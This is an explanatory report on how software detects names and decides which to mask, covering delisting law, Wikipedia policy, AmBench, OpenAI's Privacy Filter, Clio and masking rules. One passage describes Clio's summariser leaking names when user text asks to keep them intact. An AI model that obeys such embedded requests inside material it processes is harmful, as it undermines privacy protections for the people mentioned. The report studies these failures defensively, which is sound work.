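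The regulators also consider whether the person is a minor and whether they still do the same job. They say that information about a public figure's health and family should not normally appear in search results. The European Audiovisual Observatory's short summary of the list includes the context of the original publication, whether it was journalism, and whether the information relates to a criminal offence. No criterion is decisive by itself.

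Of all the legal tests, these criteria come nearest to what an assistant needs, especially when a user asks it about a person by name, because the answer is the kind of overview that worried the court. But they cannot be copied directly into a masking rule, because masking removes the name from the text itself, before anyone has complained. Delisting happens at the person's request and breaks only the link between the name and a page, which anyone can still find with other search terms. A presumption in favour of privacy therefore deprives readers of relatively little in search results, but in a newsletter it could hide the only mention of a name that they will see.

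### Which facts a public role covers

Marsh is a public figure, and public figures have a weaker claim to privacy, but only over facts tied to their role. Her status therefore doesn't mean an assistant may disclose every detail about her. Because she controls transport money, residents have an interest in her decisions and her dealings with Marlowe Transport, but hardly any in where her children go to school.

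| | Fact tied to the role or the matter | Personal fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Public person** | Marsh approved the money for the bus lane: disclose | Marsh's home address: mask |
| **Private person** | Levin asked for later hearings: depends on the reader | Levin is having chemotherapy: mask |

In these examples, the person's status affects the answer only in the middle column. An assistant that discloses everything about anyone it judges to be famous will get the top right-hand cell wrong.

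There is a good argument for reading "tied to the role" broadly. In *Gertz*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an earlier statement that the public's interest extends to "anything which might touch on an official's fitness for office". A secret loan or a drinking problem could qualify, and officials could hide misconduct if they decided for themselves what was personal. Reporters often can't tell in advance which private facts will matter.

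Even on the generous reading, someone must be able to state the connection. If Marsh's treatment meant that a deputy would decide on the bus lane, residents would have a reason to know that she was away. If Okafor had moved and no longer qualified for his seat, they would have a reason to know that he had moved. They would not need her diagnosis or his new house number. An assistant can often keep the relevant part of a personal fact by generalising it, for example to "on medical leave" or "no longer lives in the area".

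Masking a public figure's name may not be enough to protect a private fact about them. Suppose the thread mentions that Marsh's brother is in a clinic. The newsletter has to name Marsh as the minister who approved the money, so readers would still recognize her if the assistant called her "a politician" two sentences later. The assistant would have to leave out the fact about her brother. Masking software usually handles one entity at a time, but the harm often comes from the link between a name and a fact. Costeja González wanted Google to break that kind of link.

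### What Wikipedia does with people known for one event

Wikipedia's volunteer editors face a similar problem on a large scale. The site's biographies of living persons policy requires them to write conservatively, with regard for the subject's privacy, and to consider possible harm to living people. They must immediately remove contentious material that lacks a good source, even if it is flattering. The policy also excludes home addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, for heads of state as much as for minor actors. This is an example of the role-related limit, since being notable enough for an article doesn't justify publishing a person's contact details.

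Wikipedia's guideline *Notability (people)* has a special rule for people known for a single event. If editors have enough material only about one notable event, they should title the article after the event and not the person. The guideline's example, "Travis Walton incident", still contains the man's name, so the rule limits the article's scope more than it hides anyone. It keeps the article from growing into a biography that covers the person's childhood, divorce and current employer.

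The living persons policy goes further for people whose names have not spread widely, advising editors that it is often better to leave out a private individual's name when readers lose little context. An assistant could adopt this rule almost unchanged for text it writes for publication. The rule would be too strict for private messages, because anyone can read an encyclopedia article for years, whereas an email to the hearings clerk has one reader. The secretary's assistant also often can't check whether reliable sources have already named someone, as Wikipedia's editors can, because nobody has published anything about most of the people in an email thread.

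### How annotators judged fame

Researchers who build collections of masked text have to apply these distinctions to each name. In *Examining the Feasibility of Off-the-Shelf Algorithms for Masking Directly Identifiable Information*, Dorn, Nobles and colleagues (2020) labelled 709 English tweets from 2018 and tried to mark only the names of people who were not public figures. They recognised national figures easily but had trouble with local ones, such as mayors, so they relied on Twitter's verified mark, which the company then gave to accounts it considered of public interest.

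This gave them a consistent answer, but it left the decision to a company with its own purposes. A mayor who never applied for the mark would count as private. The mark's meaning also changed when Twitter began selling it to subscribers in late 2022 and removed the old marks the following spring, so the same rule today would partly sort people by whether they pay.

Dorn and colleagues' masking tool, Nightjar, also used the verified mark in a way that breaks the role-related limit. It removed phone numbers and email addresses only from the tweets of unverified accounts, so it would have left in a verified journalist's private number, or a stranger's number that the journalist had posted. The labelled tweets contained only two phone numbers, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal this problem. The tool could not tell famous people's names from private people's, and it also mistook other words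 for names. About six in seven of the items it flagged as people were not on the researchers' list.

Riabi, Mahamdi and colleagues (2024) wanted to release posts in English, French and Arabic for research on detecting radicalisation. In *Cloaked Classifiers*, they replaced private people's names with realistic false ones but kept the names of public figures, including politicians, journalists and authors. They added a category for influencers, based on social media presence, number of followers and appearances in mainstream media. They kept influencers' names in the text, but not their personal phone numbers or addresses.

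The annotators still struggled to classify a journalist on a small news website, scholars and lesser-known authors, who might each be known to a few thousand people. Gertz was in much the same position, but the judges could examine his part in one controversy, whereas the annotators often had only a short post. They masked names when in doubt, which was reasonable for a dataset about extremism, where a mistake could help someone violent find a person, but the same habit would hide Okafor's name from his own voters.

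One English post listed an academic's professional email addresses and phone numbers to encourage harassment over the academic's political beliefs. The academic had some public status, and universities print such work contacts on their websites, but Riabi and colleagues still removed them. A fact tied to a public role is usually safe to repeat, but not when someone shares it for a purpose as hostile as this.

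Neither study measured how much people agree about who is a public figure. One person labelled the tweets. Riabi and colleagues had one annotator for each language, who discussed difficult decisions with the others. The researchers found high agreement on the separate task of finding and classifying names, but two people can agree that "J. Martin" is a person's name without agreeing that Martin is a public figure.

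### Hard cases

A test based on role works better for Okafor, the councillor, than the fame rule, which masked him. He holds elected office, and the newsletter reports something he did in that office, so his name, his objection and his council email address can stay. If the secretary asked for a summary for a cousin abroad, the assistant might leave out his name because the cousin has no use for it, though privacy would not require this.

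**A crime victim.** Suppose someone robbed Levin on her way home from a hearing and the local paper named her. The crime is news, but as in *Firestone*, public interest in it does not make her a public figure. She did nothing to seek attention. *Online publication of court records* (Allard, Béziaud and Gambs, 2020) describes how courts in many countries commonly hide the identities of sexual-offence victims and of children in youth courts, even though open justice is a founding principle. Riabi and colleagues masked private victims who had died, out of respect for their memory and privacy. The newsletter can warn people about the robbery and call her "a resident".

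If Levin starts a campaign for better street lighting and tells the story of the robbery at public meetings, she becomes a limited-purpose public figure, and omitting her name would deny her credit she may well want. That status doesn't extend to her chemotherapy, which is unrelated to the campaign.

**A viral poster.** A resident writes an angry post about the bus lane, expecting forty friends to read it, and three million people do. *Gertz* supports arguments on both sides. The resident did enter a public controversy and perhaps hoped to influence it, but one post is far less involvement than Walters's radio programmes, and the resident has no comparable way to answer critics once the attention moves on. Wikipedia's approach of covering the event and not the person works well here. The assistant can report what the post said and that it spread widely. It has no good reason to add the writer's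 employer, and if the post appeared under a nickname, it should not supply the legal name. After a year, even the nickname may be unnecessary.

If Marsh leaves politics, her approval of the bus lane remains a public act, and a history of the road written in 2040 should still name her. Her new job and her whereabouts gradually become as private as anyone's, though residents would have an obvious reason to hear about the job if it were with Marlowe Transport. An assistant should therefore consider the office she held at the time when it describes an official act, and her current role when it describes her present life.

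The case for treating Priya Nair as a public figure is weaker because she announced hearings but made no decisions. Ten years after she leaves the council, a summary of the old minutes could call her "a planning officer" and lose almost no useful information.

A celebrity's child can be famous without having chosen anything, so the argument from voluntary exposure doesn't apply. European regulators are more likely to require delisting when the person was a minor at the time of publication, and Wikipedia's policy has a strong presumption of privacy for relatives who are not notable themselves. When a parent posts family photographs, the child has not chosen the exposure. If the thread mentions which school Marsh's nine-year-old son attends, the assistant should leave the school out.

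Adult children of public figures are harder to classify. The European Court of Human Rights considered Princess Caroline a public figure even though she was prominent largely because of her family. A minister's adult son who wins a council contract also has a role in the matter himself, and his relationship to the minister is then the most important fact about him.

Suppose a second Helen Marsh lives on the street and is three months behind with her subscription to the residents' association. An assistant that recognises the name as the minister's might leave it in. That would expose a private person's debt and lead some readers to think the minister owed the money. Public-figure status belongs to a particular person, not to everyone who shares her name. An email address or job title in the thread may show which Helen Marsh the writer meant. If there is any doubt, the assistant should leave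 the name out of the draft and ask the secretary, who probably knows both women.

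## How software finds names and recognises well-known people

To treat the two Helen Marshes correctly, an assistant has to notice that "Helen Marsh" is a name, work out which woman the writer meant, and judge whether she is a public figure in this matter. These tasks are separate, and software can succeed at one and fail at the next. It may spot the name but confuse the neighbour with the minister, or identify the minister correctly but treat everything about her as public.

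Developers often combine all three in one instruction. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) reprints two examples. The first is from Rescriber, a tool that helps people remove personal details from what they type into chatbots. It asks a language model to find names and other details of a real person "not in a public context". The second is from Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude without staff reading the conversations. One Clio prompt has Claude rate summaries from 1 (identifies someone) to 5 (identifies nobody). Its worked examples give a 5 to questions about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, and a 1 to a summary about a John Smith who is quarrelling with his girlfriend. They also give a 5 to a summary that names the missing person in a well-known investigation, though that person is not obviously a public figure.

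Combined instructions like these make errors hard to trace. If Okafor's name is left unmasked in the newsletter, the software may have classified a councillor's objection as public business, or it may have failed to detect the name.

### Names that look like something else

Pham and colleagues mainly tested whether software notices names. They took large lists of real names, mostly from genealogy sites and Wikidata (a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia), and kept those that differ by exactly one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. Examples include Canad (Canada), Versache (Versace) and Adomite (adamite, a mineral). They dropped any name that also belongs to a thing, so the right answer was always "person". The remaining names, about 12,000, form the AmBench test.

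Pham and colleagues put each name into five short texts that could describe either a person or a thing. In one, the writer is searching for Adomite and adds that "the subject holds secrets waiting to be uncovered". They gave the texts, with Rescriber's instruction, to 12 language models. They also tried Flair, an older kind of name tagger, and PrivateAI, a commercial product. For comparison, they used 200 popular American first names. The table gives the percentage of names that some of these systems found.

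| System | Popular first names | Ambiguous names, average | Organisation-like | Mineral-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6 | 82 | 65 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3 | 78 | 68 | 47 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.6 | 78 | 46 | 61 |
| Flair | 96.5 | 76 | 83 | 41 |
| PrivateAI | 99.5 | 63 | 65 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | 97.4 | 62 | 59 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 98.1 | 57 | 67 | 10 |

Rescriber's wording would have let a model skip a name because it seemed public, but the models' written reasoning suggests that they simply mistook the people for things. If software labels Versache a company, it will still mask the name when the user also wants companies masked. But the models often gave mineral-like names no label at all, so no later step could have masked them.

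The models were also inconsistent. GPT-5-mini, the best of them, recognised some names in certain texts but missed the same names in others. This happened with at least a tenth of the names in every category except place-like names. A model like this could easily miss at least one mention of a name in a long email thread.

These figures are a poor guide to how often software misses names in ordinary email, because Pham and colleagues chose both the names and the sentences to be confusing. People found the test hard too. In a survey of 204 volunteers, which concentrated on names that the models often got wrong, respondents recognised 66% of the ambiguous names as people and mistook 40% of the real places, companies and other things for people. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer generations usually found more names than older ones, so current models would probably do better. Still,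 the errors fall on people with ambiguous names, so a Ms Versache gets weaker protection than a Ms Smith in every document that mentions her.

A hint in the prompt helps a good deal. When Pham and colleagues added a warning about unusual names and an example very like the test items, GPT-5-mini's average rose from 82% to 93% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 71% to 94%. They call this somewhat impractical because developers must know the weakness in advance.

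They then tried the names on Clio, which first asks Claude to summarise each conversation without proper nouns. Using Clio's published prompts and Claude 3.5 Haiku, they simulated users who wanted a short text paraphrased. The summaries included the ambiguous name 3.9% of the time. When the user also asked the chatbot to keep the name intact "even if it looks like a typo", the rate rose to 18.2%, apparently because the summariser followed the user's request to the chatbot. The rate reached 35% for mineral-like names but stayed below 1% for organisation-like names.

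Popular first names also appeared in 7.6% of summaries with or without the extra request, mostly names such as Austin and Virginia that are also places. A name in a summary may not reach a human reader, because Clio later groups the summaries, discards small groups and has Claude rate the privacy of what is left. That rating was also imperfect. Among the summaries that leaked an ambiguous name because of the extra request, about one in ten received the same score as before or a better one.

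The residents' secretary could have the same problem. If someone in the thread has written "please spell my name exactly like this", an assistant that is supposed to leave the name out may take the remark as an instruction to keep it.

### How Privacy Filter labels a text

General-purpose chatbots are an expensive way to find names, and using one usually means sending the unmasked text to another company. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download and run on a laptop. It labels text in four steps and doesn't write any of its own.

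1. **Tokens.** The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. **Context.** The model represents each token in the light of its neighbours, with an attention window of 257 tokens: the token itself and 128 on each side. Most chatbots read only from left to right, but this model can also use the words that come after a name.
3. **Scores.** For each token, the model gives a probability to each of 33 labels. There are eight categories: private person, address, email, phone, web address and date, plus account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four versions, for a token that begins an item, continues it, ends it or forms the whole of it. The remaining label is "background", meaning leave alone.
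4. **Decoding.** A procedure called the Viterbi algorithm picks the best sequence of labels for the whole text, following rules about which label may come after which.

A small example with invented numbers shows why the last step is useful. Suppose that "Priya" and "Nair" are one token each. For "Priya", the model gives 0.6 to "begins a private person", 0.3 to "whole private person" and 0.1 to background. For "Nair", it gives 0.5 to background and 0.4 to "ends a private person". Taking the best label for each token separately would begin a name and never finish it, which the rules forbid. Leaving aside the extra scores that the decoder gives to transitions, the permitted sequences compare as follows:

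- begins, then ends: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- whole, then background: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15
- background, then background: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

The decoder selects the first and masks the full name; the second would have left the surname visible. Users can adjust the transition scores to make the filter mask more or less readily.

OpenAI tested how much the filter depends on context, using about 1,200 invented English examples for each of three conditions. A clue such as "this is my home landline number" came just before the detail in one condition and just after it in another. The third had no clue. The table gives recall for three of the eight categories.

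| Category | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| private_person | 0.885 | 0.994 | 0.955 |
| private_phone | 0.318 | 0.919 | 0.574 |
| private_address | 0.214 | 0.414 | 0.368 |

The filter finds most names even when the surrounding text doesn't introduce them, because names usually look like names. It finds fewer than a third of phone numbers that appear without an introduction, but some of those misses may not be errors, since a number alone doesn't show whether it belongs to a neighbour or a helpline. The filter missed more than half of the addresses even when the text introduced them, which is harder to excuse.

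The clue also has to be close by. In another test, the text announced early that a code word such as "marigold" would stand for an account number and gave the number much later. Recall fell as the distance grew. An email thread can easily have the same structure, as when Nair writes "ring me on my own mobile, it's at the bottom" and the number appears in a signature three messages down.

OpenAI says the filter can miss uncommon names, initials and regional naming conventions, and can mask public entities, places or ordinary nouns when the context is ambiguous. In a worked example in OpenAI's announcement, the filter wrongly masks a product's launch date in a business email as a private date, although that category covers only dates that identify a private person.

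### What "private_person" leaves out

The label private_person means the name of a private person, including a username that identifies someone specific. To apply it, the filter has to detect a name and classify its owner as private, with no separate step for finding out who the owner is. It also has no label for a public person. A minister's name classified as public gets the same background label as "the" or "bus", and so does a neighbour's name that the filter misses, so a reader can't tell from the output which of the two happened.

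OpenAI claims in its announcement that Privacy Filter is better at distinguishing public information from information about private individuals. The published results don't test this directly for names, though it may be true. On PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic collection, the filter's precision was 94% and its recall 98%. OpenAI mapped all of that collection's first names and surnames to private_person, so a filter that masked every name would have scored well on names, and leaving a politician's name unmasked would not have raised its score.

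Privacy Filter's much lower score on SPY, a synthetic set of medical consultations and legal questions, is also less informative than it looks. Precision was only 0.414, so nearly six in ten of the tokens that the filter masked counted as mistakes. However, SPY treats only the question writer's own details as private. If Levin asked a lawyer how to make her landlord, a Mr Price, repair the heating, Privacy Filter would mask both names, as its definition requires. Under SPY's rule, masking Levin's name is correct and masking Price's is an error, so precision would be 50% even though the filter recognised both names.

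Further training supports this reading. Precision rose to 0.888 after OpenAI trained the filter on 1% of SPY's training examples, and to 0.963 with 10%. Such rapid improvement suggests that the filter could already recognise names but had been following a different policy. That difference probably explains most of the low score, but not necessarily all of it, because the new training also taught the filter SPY's unusual account numbers, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of the original errors involved other people's details.

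OpenAI has also trained an internal version that labels private addresses separately from public ones, such as an official state residence. These labels would at least show a user that the software had detected an address and classed it as public. They would not be enough to decide cases like Okafor's, which depend on what he did and who will read about it. Users cannot give Privacy Filter that kind of information when they run it, because changing its policy requires more training.

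### Known entities inside a model

Large language models are also trained on text that contains many famous names. A developer might use a model's familiarity with a name as a test of fame, keeping the names it recognises and masking the rest.

Researchers have found something like a familiarity signal inside models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two versions of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and dropped the cases in between. Then they used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate patterns, to look for patterns active for one group and not the other.

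Some patterns worked for all four kinds of entity. One was active for "Michael Jordan", and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan". These patterns also affected the model's answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" pattern, the smaller model declined to answer almost every question about unfamiliar entities, as well as one about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" pattern could make it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

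Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default. A "known entities" pattern, active for Michael Jordan but not for the unknown Michael Batkin, switches that default off. The pattern sometimes misfires when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, and the model then makes up a plausible answer.

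Ferrando and colleagues measured whether a model can recall facts about something. A model is more likely to recall facts about famous people, because they appear in a great deal of text. But someone can also appear in a great deal of text by posting on forums for twenty years, publishing papers on soil chemistry, or being the victim in a notorious trial. Even when the signal does track fame, it doesn't indicate whether a particular fact about the person is connected with a public role.

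### What GPT-4o guessed about ordinary people

Models can also produce correct details about people who are not famous. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, built a tool that gives a model someone's full name and an unfinished sentence, such as "Jane Doe's eye colour is" followed by two letters, which the model completes into a word. The tool repeats this with several wordings and many pairs of letters, and reports high confidence if the answers keep converging on one value.

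They first compared 100 public figures with 100 invented names on eight models. Confidence was generally higher for the public figures, so a model's familiarity with a name is some evidence of fame. Then 303 residents of EU countries tried the tool on themselves with GPT-4o, and 45% of its top guesses were right. Accuracy was at least 60% for 11 of the 50 kinds of detail on offer, including gender (94%), sexual orientation (83%), native language (78%) and eye colour (74%). The tool did badly on height, weight and date of birth.

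Confidence scores for the ordinary participants had two peaks instead of forming one group between the scores for famous and invented people. Staufer and Morehouse attribute this to differences in how much of people's lives is online, or in how well models retain different kinds of detail. A cut-off that kept every celebrity's name would therefore probably let through some private people's names. High confidence could also be meaningless, since models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number, often for people who don't exist.

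It is less clear how much GPT-4o had actually learned about the participants. Accuracy was 50% among people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28% among those who thought it did not, which suggests that the model inferred a lot from the name itself. But accuracy was 61% for details that people had seen or put online and 32% for other details, a difference that memorisation would explain better. Surprisingly, having a rare name made little difference.

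Staufer and Morehouse argue that GPT-4o was not simply guessing, because it was often right about less common traits, such as blue eyes. But the pairs of letters included the first two letters of the true answer, among 20 random pairs, and "Bl" is a strong hint for an eye colour. The tool corrects for this, though perhaps not completely, by comparing each name with an anonymous "this person". In a follow-up, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) accept that an output alone cannot show whether a model recalled a record, inferred the answer from cues or relied on what is common in the population.

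When an assistant is deciding whether to mask a name, its ability to state correct facts about the person is weak evidence that the person is famous. If it tests whether Ruth Levin is well known by asking itself for facts about her, it may get her gender and native language right even though she is a private person.

### Namesakes, newcomers and local names

The familiarity test checks only the name, which several people may share. Staufer and colleagues warn that a model may assign a celebrity's attributes to someone with the same or a similar name. Adding context, such as a town or a job, helps to distinguish them, but it can also lead a model to stereotype people from that town or in that job. With the two Helen Marshes, the test makes the more harmful kind of error, because the software would reveal the neighbour's debt on the basis of the minister's fame.

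Models make the opposite error with people who became famous recently. Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 songs released after their models' training data ended, and the "unknown" pattern was active more often for these titles. A model trained last year would not recognise a minister who took office last week, so a rule based on familiarity would mask a name that readers expect to see. The model would still recognise someone who left public life a decade ago. Staufer and colleagues add that it is largely unclear how models distinguish current facts from outdated ones.

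Local fame is probably the most common difficulty in everyday documents. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, notes that models tend to lump together people who rarely appear in the training data, which limits how well they can reproduce anything unique about them. Okafor is likely to be one of these people, although every household that gets the newsletter can vote for or against him. An assistant doesn't need to have heard of him, because it can read in the thread that he is a councillor and what he said about the route. This is better evidence of his role than familiarity with his name. Dorn and colleagues had difficulty with mayors partly because tweets rarely include that much context.

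Software's ability to find names and recognise well-known people varies by language. Ferrando and colleagues worked in English, and both name audits used English probe sentences in Latin script. In an Arabic experiment described in *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. A model that makes this mistake may well fail to recognise a politician whom millions of people read about only in Arabic. On synthetic texts in 13 languages other than English, Privacy Filter's recall ranged from 0.80 in Hausa to 0.93 in Portuguese. It would therefore miss a private person's name somewhat more often in Hausa than in Portuguese, while a general model might mask the name of a Hausa-speaking minister who rarely appeared in its training data.

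### Looking people up

The obvious remedy is to check fame against sources outside the model. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), a study of how models judge people when a text lacks the relevant evidence, chose its public figures by Wikipedia page views and Wikidata entries, and checked its control names against Wikidata to exclude anyone notable. Other researchers can repeat and date such a check more easily than they can a model's recognition of a name. But page views only measure how much interest a person attracts, and many councillors have no Wikipedia article even though they hold public office.

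A web search finds more people. It would find a minister appointed last week and the council's page about Okafor. It would also find something about most private people, so the existence of results proves very little about whether someone is well known. The assistant would have to read the results for evidence of a role and make sure that they concern the right person.

Searching for a name can itself compromise privacy. To find out whether Levin is a public figure, the assistant sends her name to a search company. If it adds "chemotherapy" to narrow the results, it discloses her illness to that company before deciding whether it should. The results may also reveal her street, employer and relatives to the assistant, which could inadvertently include them in a later answer. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) examines the privacy risks of language models aggregating people's public traces in this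 way. Looking up every name in every email would build a small profile of each person mentioned, most of whom have no public role.

The assistant can avoid much of this by looking up offices instead of people. It can fetch the council's list of members and compare the names on the user's own computer, so the council's website receives only a request for the list. A downloaded copy of Wikidata would work similarly for national figures. Neither would help with a campaigner or a viral poster, who holds no office. A list of members also would not show which of two people with the same name had written an email. In those cases, the assistant could ask the user's permission to search, and leave the name out if the user refuses.

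## Rules for deciding which names to mask

After software finds the names in a text and some information about their owners, it needs a rule for deciding which names to hide. Companies and researchers have tried at least five kinds. A block list hides particular names entered in advance. Masking by entity type hides everything of a certain kind, such as every phone number. An author-based rule hides only the details of whoever wrote the text. A relevance rule hides anything the assistant doesn't need in order to answer a question. With a relation-based rule, the decision depends on how the text connects each entity with the others.

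The table applies all five to the residents' newsletter. Its assumptions are that nobody in the thread is on the block list, and that Okafor, Levin and Nair each wrote a message but Marsh did not.

| Entity | Assumed right answer | Block list | Entity type | Author | Relevance | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Marsh, minister | keep | keep | mask | keep | keep | keep |
| Tom Okafor, councillor | keep | keep | mask | mask | keep | keep |
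| Ruth Levin, neighbour | mask | keep | mask | mask | mask | mask |
| Priya Nair, planning officer | keep | keep | mask | mask | mask | mask |
| Nair's personal mobile | mask | keep | mask | mask | mask | mask |
| Council helpline | keep | keep | mask | keep | keep | keep |
| Marlowe Transport | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| **Leakage** | | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
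| **Over-masking** | | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The three rules on the right do fairly well only because the thread happens to suit them. A small change to the thread or to the secretary's request is enough to make each one fail.

### Block lists

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. When a reply reached the name, ChatGPT showed an error message and ended the chat. Users soon found other names with the same effect, including Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, both American law professors, and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor.

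OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon use the name again. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy, but it did not publish a list of names or explain how a name got onto one. Reporters inferred that OpenAI kept a fixed list outside the model and that some of the names belonged to people who had complained. ChatGPT had invented serious accusations against Hood and Turley, and Hood had threatened to sue. That would account for their names, but reporters had no clear explanation for Zittrain's.

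A list like this compares strings of letters, so it blocks a matching name regardless of which person the writer meant. Many people are called David Mayer, and a block meant to protect one of them would also hide the others. TechCrunch pointed to one, a theatre historian who had already had years of trouble because a wanted man had used the same name as an alias.

In the table, the block list fails to mask both private details because neither Levin nor Nair has asked for protection. Suppose a different Helen Marsh, in another town, complains about false claims and gets her name added to the list. The assistant can then no longer name the minister, and if it behaves as ChatGPT did, it can't finish the newsletter. The list's owner could add a town or a job to each entry, but then the software would have to work out which Helen Marsh a text refers to, and the list would no longer be simple.

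Block lists suit phone numbers better than names, because a number normally reaches one subscriber. If Nair's mobile number were on a list, an assistant could withhold it everywhere without affecting anyone else. A list might also have spared the Spanish engineer some of the calls meant for a pharmacy once he had complained, but it can't protect people who don't yet know they need it.

### Masking by entity type

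The cautious rule masks by type, hiding every person's name and every phone number. Common privacy tools work this way. Microsoft's Presidio, a popular program, combines a name tagger with patterns for things like phone numbers. *SPY* (Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov, 2025) describes it as treating every entity of a given type as personal.

The rule works well for types whose members all need the same treatment. In Lee's Korean documents, all 1,044 resident registration numbers and all 1,576 dates of birth are labeled "mask", so software can hide every one correctly without considering context. Of the email addresses, 1,233 should be masked and 1,653 kept, so treating them all the same way either leaks the first group or hides the second unnecessarily.

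Lee trained six classifiers to choose between "mask" and "keep" and gave them progressively more information. Each score below is the average of two F1 scores, one for each label. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is low if either is low.

| What the classifier sees | Score, range over six models |
|---|---|
| Entity type only | 65–68 |
| Type and the name or number itself | 80–83 |
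| The sentence containing it | 98–99 |
| The full document | 99 |

A single sentence gave the classifiers nearly everything they needed. That is encouraging, but the task is probably harder in ordinary correspondence, because most of the details to keep were in sentences that a language model had written specifically to show their role, such as one saying that an address is the department's inquiry channel. In an email thread, the explanation can be much further from the detail it explains.

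### Protecting only the writer

SPY, the synthetic collection on which Privacy Filter had low precision, contains 4,197 legal questions and 4,491 medical consultations. Savkin and colleagues wanted a test that software could not pass just by finding names. Software can easily find the name of Microsoft's chief executive and Apple's support number, for example, but nobody needs to hide them. They needed a simple rule to produce thousands of labelled texts without human annotators, so they counted details about each text's author as private and everything else as not private.

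They applied the rule while generating the texts. The language model Llama-3-70B first wrote a question with no personal details. It then added placeholders for details such as the writer's name, address and phone number, and software replaced these with invented values. Finally, the model added names, numbers and addresses unrelated to the writer.

Type-based masking did badly on this test. On the legal questions, Presidio found 79% of the writers' names, but fewer than one in five of the names it flagged counted as correct. Llama-3-70B, instructed to extract only the writer's details, reached 65% precision and 69% recall on names. A much smaller model that Savkin and colleagues trained on the medical texts reached 87% precision and 93% recall on the legal questions, so software can learn to recognise the writer's details.

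It is less clear that those are the right details to protect. In one SPY text, a marketing coordinator called Nuria Batista writes that a client is threatening legal action, and gives the name and office address of an attorney, Emily Brown. A general name tagger flagged both women, and Savkin and colleagues counted flagging Brown as a mistake. That is reasonable for a lawyer at a business address. But if Batista had given her sister's name and home address, the same rule would have counted flagging those as a mistake too. Even SPY departs slightly from this rule, since its instructions for generating phone numbers treat a relative's number as the writer's own.

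To apply the rule to the newsletter, someone must also decide who counts as the writer. In the table, everyone who sent a message counts, so the rule hides Okafor's name because he wrote to his own constituents, even though that is the most public thing he does in the thread. If only the secretary counts, because she pasted the text into the assistant, the rule hides nothing and both private details leak.

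The rule fails more seriously when someone else tells Levin's story. Suppose Levin never wrote to the thread, and a neighbour explained that she was missing the hearings because of chemotherapy. Levin is then not an author, however "author" is interpreted, so the newsletter prints her name. The rule gives the least protection to people who are absent from the conversation and can't object.

Savkin and colleagues acknowledge that SPY does not cover private information about people close to the author, and they say nobody should use the dataset or models trained on it in a working product. The rule is a tolerable approximation for SPY's original setting, in which one person describes a problem and asks for advice. But it now has influence beyond that setting, because other researchers use SPY to compare detectors. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) tests its own model and four others, including OpenAI's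 Privacy Filter, on 200 SPY texts. In that test too, a detector loses points for flagging information about anyone but the writer.

### Relevance to a question

People who ask a chatbot for advice often tell it more than it needs. *CAPID* (Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse supervisor with chronic back pain who lives in Springfield, has two children and wants to know how to be less tired after long shifts. Only the job and the back pain affect the answer, so a relevance rule would keep those and mask the town and the children before the question goes to an outside company's model.

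Ponomarenko and colleagues trained small models that can run on the user's computer to make this choice. They first had larger models generate short first-person texts, each with a question and a mixture of relevant and irrelevant details. Then they removed obvious hints from the questions, so that "tiredness caused by ongoing treatment" became "tiredness". Five annotators corrected the labels, marking a detail as relevant only if a correct answer would be impossible or extremely difficult without it. The set has 2,307 texts, including 200 for testing.

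On the test texts, their best models judged relevance correctly for 93% of the details they had found, compared with 84% for GPT-4.1-mini. They also tried 150 real Reddit posts, though they wrote the questions for 100 of them. On these posts, the larger of their two models scored 80% and GPT-4.1-mini scored 69%. The trained model still judged about a third of the irrelevant details to be relevant, so it would have sent them to the outside company. For 80% of the posts, a GPT-4 judge preferred answers based on the model's selective masking to answers based on full masking.

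The right rule also depends heavily on the task. In the collection, health details were relevant 56% of the time, occupations 52%, names only about 1%, and identifiers such as ID numbers never. Someone asking for advice about their own life could let software mask every name and lose almost nothing. The newsletter has to name the councillor who objected, but it doesn't need to include anyone's diagnosis.

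In *PII-Bench*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2026) set a similar task for texts about several people. For each of their 2,842 samples, they put a set of personal details into a description, picked a few of them, and had a language model write a query that required those few. The software then has to find the smallest set of details that answers the query. In the hardest samples, the texts average between seven and eight people and about 51 details, which is closer to a long email thread than to one person's request for advice.

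Graduate students with experience in privacy research scored between 90 and 95 on F1, depending on the set, when they picked out the relevant details. GPT-4o reached 77 on the full masking task, and the models did worse when Shen and colleagues tested only their judgment of relevance. The models were much better at finding personal details than at deciding which ones a query needed. These tests are from early 2025, so current models would probably do better. Ponomarenko and colleagues object that PII-Bench covers only jobs and that its queries refer to the relevant details too explicitly. If they are right about the queries, real questions would be harder.

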